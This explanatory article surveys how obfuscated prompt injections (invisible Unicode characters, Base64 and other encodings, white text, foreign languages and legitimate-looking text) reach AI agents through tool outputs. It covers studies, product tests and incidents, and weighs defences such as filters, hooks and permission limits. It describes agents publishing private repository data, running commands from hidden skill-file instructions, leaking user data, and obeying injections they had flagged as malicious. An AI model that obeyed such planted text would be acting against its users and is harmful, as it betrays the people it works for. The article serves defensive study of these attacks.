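# Obfuscated instructions hidden in tool outputs and intermediate reasoning

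## How an AI agent comes to read a stranger's instructions

An AI agent is a large language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading what they return until it finishes a task. The tools may search the web, open files, run commands or fetch email. The text or images they return are called tool output, and strangers write much of it. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places an instruction in that material, hoping the agent will read it during ordinary work and act against its user's wishes. According to *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), security researchers widely consider this the leading threat to AI agents.

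Some attackers also obfuscate the instruction, which means changing its written or displayed form so that a person or a filter does not recognise it. For instance, they may use invisible characters, an encoding or another language. A filter is a program or classifier that inspects text before the agent reads it, or actions before the agent carries them out. Whether obfuscation gets more instructions past an agent's safeguards depends on what those safeguards inspect, and therefore on how a stranger's text reaches the model.

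### The agent loop

Take a harmless case: a user asks a mail assistant for a summary of today's email. The language model cannot open a mailbox. It can only produce text, and an ordinary program around it, the application, does the rest. Two developer guides from the company behind the Claude models, Anthropic's *How tool use works* and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, describe the cycle. For the mail assistant it runs like this:

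1. The application sends the model a request containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, and the user's message.
2. The model replies with a structured request to call the mail tool, giving today's date.
3. The application runs the tool. Suppose it finds three messages: a colleague wants to move a meeting to Thursday, a courier announces a parcel, and a shop has sent its newsletter.
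4. The application sends the model a new request, which holds everything from the earlier one, the model's own reply, and now the text of the three emails.
5. The model processes all of this and chooses its next action. If it needs another tool, say to open an attachment, the cycle goes back to step 2. If it writes the summary and asks for no tool, the loop ends.

In Anthropic's interface, the tool output in step 4 is placed in a user message, the same type of message that carries the user's own words, but in a block with its own label. Many models also write a reasoning trace, intermediate text in which they work out what to do before answering or acting. The model reads this text too.

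Real tasks are longer, and a complex coding job can chain dozens of tool calls. Anthropic sets no limit on their number by default, so one request may pull in dozens of texts that the user has never seen. Some tools run outside the developer's application. When a model uses web search on Anthropic's servers, the company runs the search and feeds the results back to the model, possibly several times, before the application receives anything. The developer therefore cannot screen those results before the model reads them, and has to rely on the provider.

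By step 5 of the mail example, the model has read text from five parties, even though nothing has gone wrong. They are the developer, the user, the colleague, the courier and the shop, which needed only an email address to reach the model.

### Direct and indirect injection

Researchers first studied prompt injection as something that users did to applications. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) examined two attacks that a malicious user might make on products built on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. Goal hijacking turns the application to a purpose other than the developer's, and prompt leaking makes it reveal the developer's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough, so the attacker needed little skill. The paper won the best paper award at the NeurIPS 2022 ML Safety Workshop, according to its summary page.

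In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and controls the user's message, while the developer controls the system prompt and the tools. The attack mostly harms the developer.

A few months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) asked in *Not what you've signed up for* what happens if someone other than the user does the prompting. Their attacker has no access to the application, but writes text and puts it where the application is likely to retrieve it. The user is innocent and usually the victim. The user still controls the request, and the developer still controls the system prompt and the tools. The attacker controls only one piece of content, but if the model obeys it, the attacker can do whatever the user has let the agent do.

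Greshake and colleagues showed such attacks working against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines, and test applications they built on GPT-4. They also classified how attackers deliver the instructions. An attacker can publish them on a web page or in a code repository for a search to find, send them in an email, or trick users into copying and pasting them into the prompt. In 2023 they found that text invisible to a person reading a web page could steer Bing Chat's browser sidebar. They argued that these attacks are cheap and require little technical knowledge compared with earlier attacks on machine-learning systems.

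Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, that included an attack on a similar mail assistant. In this scenario, a user asks the assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls part of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark another email, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user gets a tidy summary but misses the deadline.

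Whether an instruction is an injection often cannot be judged from its wording alone, because it also depends on what the user wanted and whom the system trusts. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that tells the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarise the document should report that instruction, but an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions can treat it as a legitimate order. Likewise, an agent asked only to summarise the colleague's email about Thursday should mention the request and leave the calendar alone. The sender matters too, since a request for confidential financial details may be routine from a colleague and an attack from an outsider.

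### One sequence of tokens

The system prompt, the user's request, tool output such as the emails, and the model's own earlier reasoning all reach a language model as one continuous sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation. The model produces output by repeatedly predicting the next token. Because the emails are in the same sequence as the user's request, the model may follow instructions in them too.

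Developers use tags to mark where the user's text begins, where a tool's output begins and so on, and each tag is meant to carry a degree of authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a scheme in which system prompts outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as commands. OpenAI calls its own ranking of instructions the chain of command and trains its models to follow the higher authority when instructions conflict. However, OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Model Spec, which contains this ranking, is partly a target and that its production models do not yet fully meet it.

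The tags reach the model through the same channel as everything else. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that because the model ultimately processes the whole context as text, carefully written content can weaken or bypass the boundary the tags draw.

In SQL injection, an attack dating from the 1990s, someone types database code into a web form, and a poorly written program pastes it into its own query, which the database then runs. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. He says that inside the model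 there is neither data nor instruction, only the next token, so prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using.

Training makes a model more likely to follow the user and less likely to follow instructions on a web page, and in most attempts that preference holds. But it is only a tendency, and its reliability depends on what the model has learned. Ye and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. The model might recognise that a command is inside tool output and ignore it for that reason, however it is phrased. Or it might have learned to recognise common attacks, in which case an unfamiliar one could succeed.

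Disguising an instruction should gain an attacker little if models track where text comes from, but it could help if they mostly recognise familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues believe that current defences rest on recognition. They point to human testers who reach success rates near 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores, and to experiments in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. They concede that the role-swapping experiments cannot show whether the role tags failed because the model misjudged the source or because it judged the source correctly and ignored the ranking.

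### Where a safeguard can stand

Suppose now that the shop's newsletter does contain a hostile instruction. There are five places where something might stop it.

A filter can inspect the emails after the mail tool returns them and before the model reads them. David C warns against the simplest kind, a list of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A stricter filter could spoil the summary by deleting the colleague's request to move the meeting, since that is also an instruction.

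If the text gets through, the model's training is next in line, with the weakness already described.

If the training fails too, the model requests a tool call that the user did not want, but the application can still check the call before running it. Anthropic lets developers attach small programs, which it calls hooks, that intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code compare every call with what the logged-in user may do. Blocking a call may not stop the attack, because the model receives the rejection message as its tool output and typically tries another approach. This persistence is useful when a legitimate task hits an obstacle, but less useful when the model is carrying out the attacker's task.

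Limits on permissions apply before the task starts. A mail summariser needs to read messages, but not to send, delete or relabel them. David C passes on a rule from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. With read-only access, the agent in the competition scenario could not have marked the deadline email as read. It could still have left the email out of the summary, since that takes no tool.

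The user can approve an agent's actions in advance or review them afterwards. TechRepublic recommends mandatory approval for actions such as payments, data exports and destructive operations. Reviewing actions afterwards is weaker protection than it sounds. Dziemian and colleagues observe that users mostly see only the final response. Tool logs are too long and complicated for most people to check, and the leading providers generally do not show users the raw reasoning trace.

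Disguising an instruction directly helps an attacker only against safeguards that read the text: the filter, the trained model, and a person who looks at the source. A rule that forbids the agent to send mail works the same way however the instruction is disguised. User approval falls between these two kinds of safeguard, because the user sees the proposed action but may never see the text that led to it.

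### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report how well these injections work as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal in a test.

A low attack success rate can be less reassuring than it looks, since an attacker needs only one success. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) therefore recommends treating the rate as the probability *p* that a given attack works, and using 1/*p* as a measure of the effort the attack requires. At *p* = 0.5%, an attacker would need 200 attempts on average to succeed once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 63% after 200 attempts and 95% after roughly 600, and sending 600 emails costs almost nothing. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures.

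Success rates also depend on what counts as a success and which attempts are included. In most of the competition's scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final response gave no sign of it. Participants could try an attack and see the result before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submitted attacks.

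The rate depends above all on what the attacker is allowed to know. The competitors saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call they had to trigger. They were also adaptive attackers, meaning they could see how the agent responded, change the attack and try again. A criminal sending a marketing email would normally know neither the wording of the user's request nor the names of the tools. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in the world. They did not test attacks that unfold over several turns, so the bound does not cover those.

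A test can also err by making its attackers too weak. If it replays a fixed list of old injections, nobody adapts to the defence, and a model that has learned to recognise that list will score very well. Chang and colleagues add that two tests may cover different attacks. They classified the attacks in nine benchmarks by properties such as whether the user can see the injection and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Most benchmarks covered a small part of the possible range, and all nine together left 13% of the possible pairings of properties untested. A defence that lets through 2% of attacks on one benchmark may therefore be weaker than one that lets through 10% on another.

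## What obfuscation is, and whom it hides text from

Attackers obfuscate an instruction to hide it, usually from the user who looks at a web page or the filter that scans it, but the model must still be able to read it. A disguise that fools the user may not fool the filter, and vice versa. White text on a white page is invisible to the user, but a filter that reads the page's source can read it as ordinary text. An instruction in a foreign language is visible to everyone, but a filter trained mostly on English attacks may not recognise it.

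*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) adds a third audience, the model's own safety training. The attacker rewords a request so that the model still understands it but is less likely to recognize it as something to refuse.

The word "hidden" also covers two properties, which Chang and colleagues separate. The text may not appear in the view a reviewer is using, or it may appear but be something the reviewer can't understand. A browser doesn't display a comment in a page's HTML, the code from which it draws the page, but anyone who opens the source can read it. An encoded string printed on the page is visible, but most people can't understand it. Both properties depend on the reviewer. Someone using a screen reader may hear an image description that a sighted user never sees, and a reviewer who knows German can understand a German instruction.

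### Five conditions

The claim that obfuscation lets injections evade safeguards bundles together five conditions. All of them must hold before the attacker gets anything.

1. **The text reaches the model.** Software first has to turn the web page, PDF or email into something the model can take in, a step known as extraction, and the instruction must survive it. This condition tests the extraction software, along with any normalisation, such as a program that removes invisible characters.
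2. **People and filters miss it.** This tests the input filter and any human review of the source. Where nobody is looking and no filter is running, the condition holds automatically and the disguise gains the attacker nothing.
3. **The model can decode it.** Strictly speaking this tests no safeguard, only the model's ability. A model that cannot read an encoding is safe from instructions written in it, but a more capable successor may not be.
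4. **The model obeys it.** This tests the model's training.
5. **The application permits the resulting action.** This tests the limits on the agent's permissions, the checks on its tool calls and the user's approval.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes these attacks in stages like those of conventional malware, and getting text into the model's context is only the first. That may be enough if the instruction asks for something the model would do anyway. Otherwise, whether the attacker achieves anything depends on the later stages.

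Each condition has some probability of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, and the chance that the whole attack works is their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain instruction always reaches the model and is always understood, but gets past filters and reviewers only 30% of the time. If the model then obeys in 10% of cases and the application permits the action in half of those, the attack works 1.5% of the time. Now suppose a disguise raises the chance of getting past filters and reviewers to 90%, but extraction destroys the instruction in 30% of cases and the model can decode only 60% of those that survive. If the other rates stay the same, the attack works about 1.9% of the time. The disguise triples the chance of getting past filters and reviewers but raises the overall success rate by about a quarter.

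A study showing that a disguise gets past a filter therefore measures only p₂. The disguise may also change p₄, in either direction. A strange-looking string could make the model more likely to treat it as an attack, or it could differ from the attacks the model learned to refuse.

### Five kinds of disguise

Discussions of hidden prompts often run together five techniques that put different demands on the reader.

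| Disguise | What a person looking at the page sees | What a filter reading the extracted text receives | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page styling | Nothing | Usually the plain instruction | Read it |
| Invisible characters | Nothing | Unusual characters | Recover the message from them |
| Encoding | A meaningless string | The same string | Decode it |
| Change of language | Text they may not understand | Text it may not have learned to screen | Understand the language |
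| Legitimate-looking text | Ordinary content | Ordinary content | Take part of it as an instruction |

Page styling, the oldest of these, hides text from human readers, but software that reads the underlying text may find it at once. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points out that white-on-white text was once a trick for improving a site's search ranking. In 2026 a plaintiff in the United States put instructions in white 3-point type into a court filing, telling any AI that reviewed it to side with him. The judge took away his electronic filing privileges, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). Odd white gaps on the page had revealed the hidden text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. In Brazil, a court's own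 AI flagged hidden text in a filing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

Hidden text is also often harmless. Web pages contain collapsed menus and labels meant only for screen readers, and a filter that treated all hidden text as hostile would break ordinary pages. PixieBrix's *Rules reference*, which documents a tool that removes hidden text before an agent reads a page, says the tool deliberately leaves these menus and labels in place.

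Invisible characters can hide text without any page layout, so they work even in a plain text file. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which someone added such characters to a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The user trusted the file and could not see the addition, but Claude read it and acted on it. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of injection techniques, also separates invisible characters from styling. It classifies invisible characters and encodings as forms of the attack text, and text coloured like its background as a way of delivering it.

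Encoding text and changing its language both leave it in plain view. Chang and colleagues put them in one category because a reviewer has to convert the text before understanding it, but they pose different problems for a filter. A filter can reject a long encoded string in a customer's email without decoding it, because the string looks odd, but it cannot reject French for that reason if some customers write in French.

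The last technique leaves the text in plain view and makes it look legitimate. McHugh calls this semantic camouflage, in contrast to perceptual camouflage, which conceals or transforms the content. One case that Chang and colleagues classify began with a public bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report looked like a normal problem, and a user asked an agent to deal with it. The agent fetched information from the user's private projects and published it. Normalisation would not have helped, because the report contained no odd characters to remove. Text that imitates an agent's own reasoning also belongs in this group.

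Attackers can combine the techniques. In McHugh's example of a CV containing white text, the CV is the believable cover and the white text is the concealment. The five techniques also don't cover some attacks, such as an instruction split across several pages that are each harmless when read alone.

### Hidden text and hidden actions

Concealing an instruction is different from concealing what the agent did after reading it. Chang and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor, and an injected instruction that makes the agent send it to the attacker as well. The supervisor still gets the report, so the task looks complete and the user has no reason to investigate, even if the instruction was plainly visible in a document that nobody opened. Conversely, an instruction in invisible characters may disrupt the user's task so obviously that the user notices immediately.

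Hidden instructions and hidden actions need different defences. Normalising the text can expose a hidden instruction, but catching a hidden action requires comparing what the agent did with what the user asked for. Checking that the task is finished and which tools the agent used is not enough. Chang and colleagues note that an attack can pass both checks if it changes only the content of an expected action and the user's task is still completed. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran mostly required hiding the agent's actions, so its success rates alone are weak evidence about disguised text.

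### What extraction keeps and loses

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes web agents that read screenshots from those that read a page's HTML and those that read its accessibility tree, a compact outline of headings, links, buttons and form fields. Screenshots come closest to what a person sees. An agent that worked only from screenshots would miss white text on a white background, as its user would, so the attack would fail at the first condition.

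Much of the variation comes from the reading software. Arcjet's *Can AI assistants actually read your documentation* reports that some assistants, but not all, apply a page's styling and remove hidden elements before passing the text to the model. *PhantomLint* (2025), a study of hidden prompts in documents, found text that one common extraction tool ignored but ChatGPT could still read.

The problem is clearest in PDFs. A PDF stores the commands for drawing characters separately from the information for recovering the text, and the standard does not require the two to agree. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) tested seven commercial AI services with documents built around 25 such mismatches. Every service passed on some text that a user could not see, and the number of mismatches that got through ranged from 12 to 21 per service. After the mismatches were removed,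 the false content did not appear in any answer in 1,260 further trials.

The model mattered less than the software that passed it the document. GPT-5.4 let through 21 mismatches when Liu and Ming reached it through OpenAI's developer interface, and 17 through Microsoft's cloud. Three Anthropic models of very different capability let through the same 15. Google's Gemini let through 12 through its developer interface and none in its web chat on one-page documents. The web chat appeared to work from an image of the page, although that protection did not hold in every test. In some mismatches no text was hidden, and the extraction software read visible columns in a different order than a person would. These results concern only the first condition, because Liu and Ming planted false claims in their documents and did not test whether a model would obey an instruction delivered the same way.

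Extraction can also destroy the evidence a filter needs. Once software has flattened a PDF into text, a white sentence in tiny type looks like any other sentence. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) argue that such a sentence is often suspicious more because of how it got into the document than because of what it says. They generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and found that a standard filter caught few of the instructions when given only the extracted text. A detector that also examined the file's structure classified 95.9% of a balanced test set correctly. It is hard to tell how much the structure contributed, since detectors using structure alone were weak, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that the result would carry over to real documents.

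A model that receives a page as plain text may lose the evidence that an instruction was hidden. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected 15,387 injections from real websites, about 87% of them invisible to visitors. They asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages, each presented in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% on the raw server response. Khodayari and colleagues think markup helps the model recognize that someone hid the instruction.

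Failed runs explain part of the gap. HTML and raw responses are long, and models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% of HTML runs and 25.8% of raw-response runs. But leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%, so they can't explain most of the gap. The snapshots are a better comparison because only 3.5% of those runs failed. However, a snapshot may also omit some hidden text, in which case the attack failed because the model never received the instruction.

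### Six instructions on a council page

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows how the conditions can occur separately. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections and asked a home-built system of AI agents about the bins. The page contained six instructions for any AI that read it. Five were hidden in an HTML comment, an image description, white text, a block that the page's styling switched off, and an element one pixel in size. The sixth was visible in a note meant for AI assistants. An agent that obeyed all six would have created a file and a task, run a command, started a second agent, sent configuration files to an outsider, and told the user that a £52 subscription was free.

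The extraction software dropped the comment and the image description. The other four instructions, three of them hidden and one visible, reached the model as ordinary page text. Saxton asked the question in three ways, one of them through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each time, the system gave the correct price and collection days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, sent messages and extra agents, and found none.

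So two instructions failed at the first condition and four at the fourth. The third condition was certain to be met, because extraction had already turned the styled text into plain words. The experiment therefore cannot show whether disguising an instruction makes a model more or less likely to obey it, because the three hidden instructions looked just like the visible one by the time the model read them.

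The fifth condition was not tested either. Saxton's system has a rule, enforced outside the model, that an agent which has read a web page may not write, send or run anything for the rest of that run. The model never tried to do any of these, so the rule was never triggered. Saxton had tested the rule separately by replaying tool calls, and trusts it more than the model's judgement because a refusal is "a behaviour, not a control". That seems right, given that the result rests on one page and one set of wordings.

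### A sixth problem on an algebra quiz

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, got a less clear-cut result. Howard prepared two versions of an algebra quiz as PDFs that looked identical on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version also had invisible text. This text contained a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, and instructions for an AI solver to name its provider and version, deal with a cryptographic signature, and include a phrase from *The Shining*. Howard gave both versions to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in fresh sessions and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

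Neither assistant reproduced the phrase, complied with the signature request or visibly identified itself. Both solved the sixth problem correctly, though they had noticed something odd. Claude noted that someone reading a printed copy would not see this problem, which existed only in the file's hidden text, and said it had answered it anyway to be complete. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions.

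One run per model on each version is too few to give a failure rate, but the results show that a model can spot hidden text and still let it change the work. In six of the 5,200 runs by Khodayari and colleagues, a model also identified the injected instruction as malicious and then followed it. A test that counts warnings would score these cases as successes for the defence.

The fifth condition doesn't stop the quiz either. Saxton's rule would block an email to an outsider, but no sensible permission system would prevent an assistant from factoring a quadratic when its task is to answer an algebra quiz.

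### Whether a harmless request is an injection

Perhaps nothing went wrong with the quiz. The answer was correct, Claude disclosed where the problem came from, and the user had asked for complete answers.

Researchers disagree on how much harm matters. Khodayari and colleagues counted any text on a page that functioned as an instruction to an AI, whatever its purpose. Their collection includes 3,096 instructions meant to identify bots, many by asking an AI to add something to its reply. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) includes teachers who hide unusual requests in white text to catch students using AI among its examples of injection. By contrast, *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injections that stay close to the user's task, assesses harm separately. Its automated judge may label an attack's goal harmful only if it has a concrete and non-trivial bad consequence, beyond just a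 changed outcome.

The definition of indirect prompt injection depends on what the user wants, so a hidden instruction may qualify even if it is harmless. If a teacher wants an answer key for the printed quiz, a sixth answer is a small nuisance, and the teacher might even be glad to learn that the file contains an extra problem. If a student submits the same answer sheet as their own work, the sixth answer exposes them, as a teacher setting a trap would want. The hidden text and the assistant's response are identical in both cases, but only the student's agent has clearly worked against its user. The student may get little sympathy, but the mechanism would be the same if the user were honest.

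The success rate depends on how success is defined. Howard's second quiz contained four hidden requests for each of two assistants, eight in all. Two of the eight requests succeeded if success means that the assistant carried out the request. Both runs count as successes if it means that hidden text changed the work, and neither does if it means a harmful result.

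## Whether models read and obey invisible or encoded text

The hidden sentences in Saxton's council page and Howard's quiz reached the model as ordinary words because extraction had already removed what hid them. Invisible characters and encodings often survive extraction, so the model has to recover the message before it can obey it. Most published success rates don't separate these two steps, which is one reason they differ so widely.

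### Why a model receives characters that a screen does not draw

Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard gives each character its own number. To display a character, a program looks up its number in a font and draws the matching shape. Some characters have no shape, such as those that control the direction of writing or help build certain emoji, and most programs draw nothing for them.

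A language model receives tokens rather than the text displayed on screen. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the stored text into these tokens without checking whether any font can display them. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) points out that displaying text and tokenising it are independent processes, so their results need not match. A user may therefore approve a short, harmless description while the model receives a longer one.

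Rashidi tested hidden instructions in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. The supplier of a tool writes its description, the user sees it once when approving the tool, and the model receives it with every later request. Rashidi planted hostile instructions in eight ways. All eight reached the text that goes to the model, but only the one in invisible characters was missing from the user's view. However, the test didn't include a model, and Rashidi's stand-in for the approval screen was designed to remove invisible characters. The test therefore confirms that invisible characters reach the model's input, but what a user would see depends on the program that displays the approval screen.

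Text that is invisible in one program may be visible in another. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports testing 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Of these, 130 left no visible trace, though some might show up in other software. When Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* linked to a file with invisible text between two brackets, some readers saw empty brackets, while others saw garbled letters because their software had misidentified the character encoding.

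The model receives unusual characters and has to work out what they stand for. Rashidi overstates this at one point by writing that the model receives the decoded instruction. Models seem to have learned to decode these characters by accident. Around the start of 2024, Riley Goodside showed that invisible instructions in pasted text could make ChatGPT call an image generator. Johann Rehberger, a security blogger quoted by Language Log, concluded that the training data must have contained such characters.

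Text in invisible or other rare characters is harder for models to read than ordinary English. A common word is often a single token, but the same word in rare characters can take many, and models have seen much less of such text in training. Ordinary ciphers cause the same problems. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) describes a simple cipher that increased the number of tokens almost eightfold. The models of the time struggled with it, though they could decode other simple ciphers that are common in training data.

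### The Reverse CAPTCHA test

In February 2026 Graves published Reverse CAPTCHA, a test of whether models act on text that programs receive but people can't see. Each of its 270 cases hides an instruction inside normal-looking text. The hidden content is a harmless trivia answer, so the reply shows whether the model acted on it, and the model has no dangerous request to refuse.

Graves used two schemes for hiding the text, two wordings of the instruction and four levels of hint about how to decode it. Graves tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running code, and collected 8,308 outputs, or about 31 per case across all the models and settings.

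Without the code tool, no model complied more than 16.9% of the time. With it, compliance ranged from 1.6% for one model to 71.2% for another. This is probably because a model without tools has to convert the characters by predicting one token after another, and a few mistakes can ruin the message. A model that can run code can write a small program to convert them exactly.

Graves expresses the effect of the tool as Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions:

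h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

An effect size of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The largest in the test was 1.37, roughly what a rise from 10% to 71% would produce. This matters for agents because a coding agent can normally run code, while a simple mail summariser may not be able to.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also differed in which of the two hiding schemes they read better. General ability doesn't explain this difference, so it probably comes from each company's training data or how their tokenisers divide the characters. A model that can't read one kind of invisible text may therefore still be able to read another.

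### Being able to decode and choosing to obey

The high compliance rates, including 71.2%, depended on hints in the prompt. Without hints, compliance was between 0% and 11%, even with the code tool.

For one model and one hiding scheme, explicit decoding instructions raised compliance by 95 percentage points, from at most 5% to at least 95%. The model could evidently read the hidden text almost every time, but it hardly ever acted on it without those instructions.

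The cases with strong hints also may not measure injection at all. If a prompt explains how to decode a hidden message, a model that decodes it and acts on it is arguably following the prompt. In an indirect injection, the hint would have to be in the attacker's email or web page, where a person or a filter might notice it. The cases without hints most closely match a hidden instruction in a stranger's email, so I would give their 0–11% far more weight than the headline figure.

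An 11% rate would still be worrying, since an attacker who made six independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. But the models in this test only had to give a harmless trivia answer, and a model that does so might still refuse to forward someone's files.

A low score is also hard to interpret. The model may have missed the hidden text, failed to decode it, or decoded it and ignored it, and only the last is resistance. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* deals with this by first measuring decoding on harmless text, then limiting the safety tests to simple ciphers for which decoding was measurable. More studies of injection should do the same.

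Explicitly telling the model to override its other instructions lowered compliance in some models and raised it in another. Known attacks often use such commands, so a model trained on those attacks may recognise the command once it has decoded the text. A model with less of that training may take the command as a clearer statement of what to do. Graves's results don't prove this explanation, but it fits the suspicion of Ye and colleagues that current defences depend on recognising familiar attacks. It also implies that disguising an instruction may no longer help the attacker once the model has decoded it.

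### Ordinary encodings

Newer models have replaced the five that Graves tested, and invisible characters are only one way of disguising text. Several later studies tried visible encodings, and most found that they made attacks less successful.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested injections on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small, old open model. The injected instructions succeeded 85.1% of the time when written plainly, 62.1% in leetspeak (which swaps letters for similar-looking digits), and 45.2% in Base64 (a standard encoding for sending data as text). On a separate set of simple instructions, the same model never obeyed the ones in Pig Latin.

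The results changed when Yu and colleagues added a defence. They estimated the difference between the model's internal state when it treats a text as an instruction and when it treats it as data, then shifted the state towards data while the model was running. They estimated this difference once from ordinary tool outputs and once from disguised examples, and tried the defence with each estimate.

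| Form of the instruction | No defence | Defence built on ordinary tool outputs | Defence built on disguised examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.1% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Reworded | 82.4% | 14.2% | 10.5% |
| Leetspeak | 62.1% | 48.5% | 22.4% |
| Base64 | 45.2% | 39.1% | 25.1% |

Plain text works best against the undefended model. Against the first defence, Base64 works more than four times as often as plain text, because the defence stops most plain instructions but few encoded ones. A test on an undefended model can therefore make encoding look useless even when it would help an attacker get past a particular safeguard. Building the defence on disguised examples closed much of the gap, but not all.

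Manjusha and Emani (2026), in *Poisoned Skills*, also found that disguise gave attacks no general advantage. In their jailbreak test, they used a poisoned skill file to try to make an agent answer questions it would normally refuse. Across seven open models, the attack succeeded 44.8% of the time with plain questions, 43.4% with invisible characters and 30.1% with phonetic spelling. The invisible-character result is weak evidence about hidden instructions, because the characters only replaced the spaces and the words stayed readable.

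The effect of phonetic spelling varied widely by model. The jailbreak's success rate fell from 31.9% to 0.4% against Llama 4 Maverick but barely changed against Gemma 4, the most vulnerable model (68.9% to 69.3%). Where it fell, Manjusha and Emani suggest that either the models couldn't understand the question or their safety training carried over to the new spelling, but their data aren't enough to tell which. The phonetic version also changed the jailbreak's formatting, which may account for part of the drop.

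Human attackers gained little from encoding either. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks using encoded or obfuscated text succeeded in 3.4% of attempts, compared with 3.2% overall. Individual products can still fail badly. In August 2026, Ars Technica reported that xAI's Grok had obeyed encrypted instructions and leaked user data (*Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*).

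### Why tests of products disagree

Security companies and bloggers usually test finished products, and their results change from month to month. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* describes 2025 tests by the security company FireTail in which invisible text affected Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek but not ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. A few months later, FireTail tried a related technique that hides text in emoji. Its *Peek a Boo 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that the technique worked on Gemini and, on the second attempt, on Grok, but failed on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant.

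Claude's good record in these tests doesn't extend to every product built on it. In early 2026, Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* showed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, following invisible instructions in a skill file and running a command. The user had switched on automatic approval for such commands. When the blogger tried again on February 10, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused, but the blogger couldn't tell whether this change was a deliberate fix. At about the same time, the claude.ai website had no such protection for skills.

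A product may remove invisible characters before the model receives them, warn the model about them, or do nothing. A failed attack on a product therefore doesn't show that the underlying model can't read the text, and a developer who uses the same model without that protection may get a different result. A successful demonstration proves that an attack can work, but not how often.

### Whether more capable models are more exposed

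A more capable model can decode more hidden text, so it should be easier to attack. Trend Micro, another security company, found some support for this in older models. On one test of invisible text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 87.5% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the earlier Claude 3 Sonnet and 3.1% for Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model. But an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied only 56.3% of the time. Claude 3 Opus, the largest of its generation, complied 12.5% of the time, slightly less than the small Claude 3 Haiku at 15.6%. The percentages are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests about 32 attempts per model. The difference between Opus and Haiku may therefore be a single attempt.

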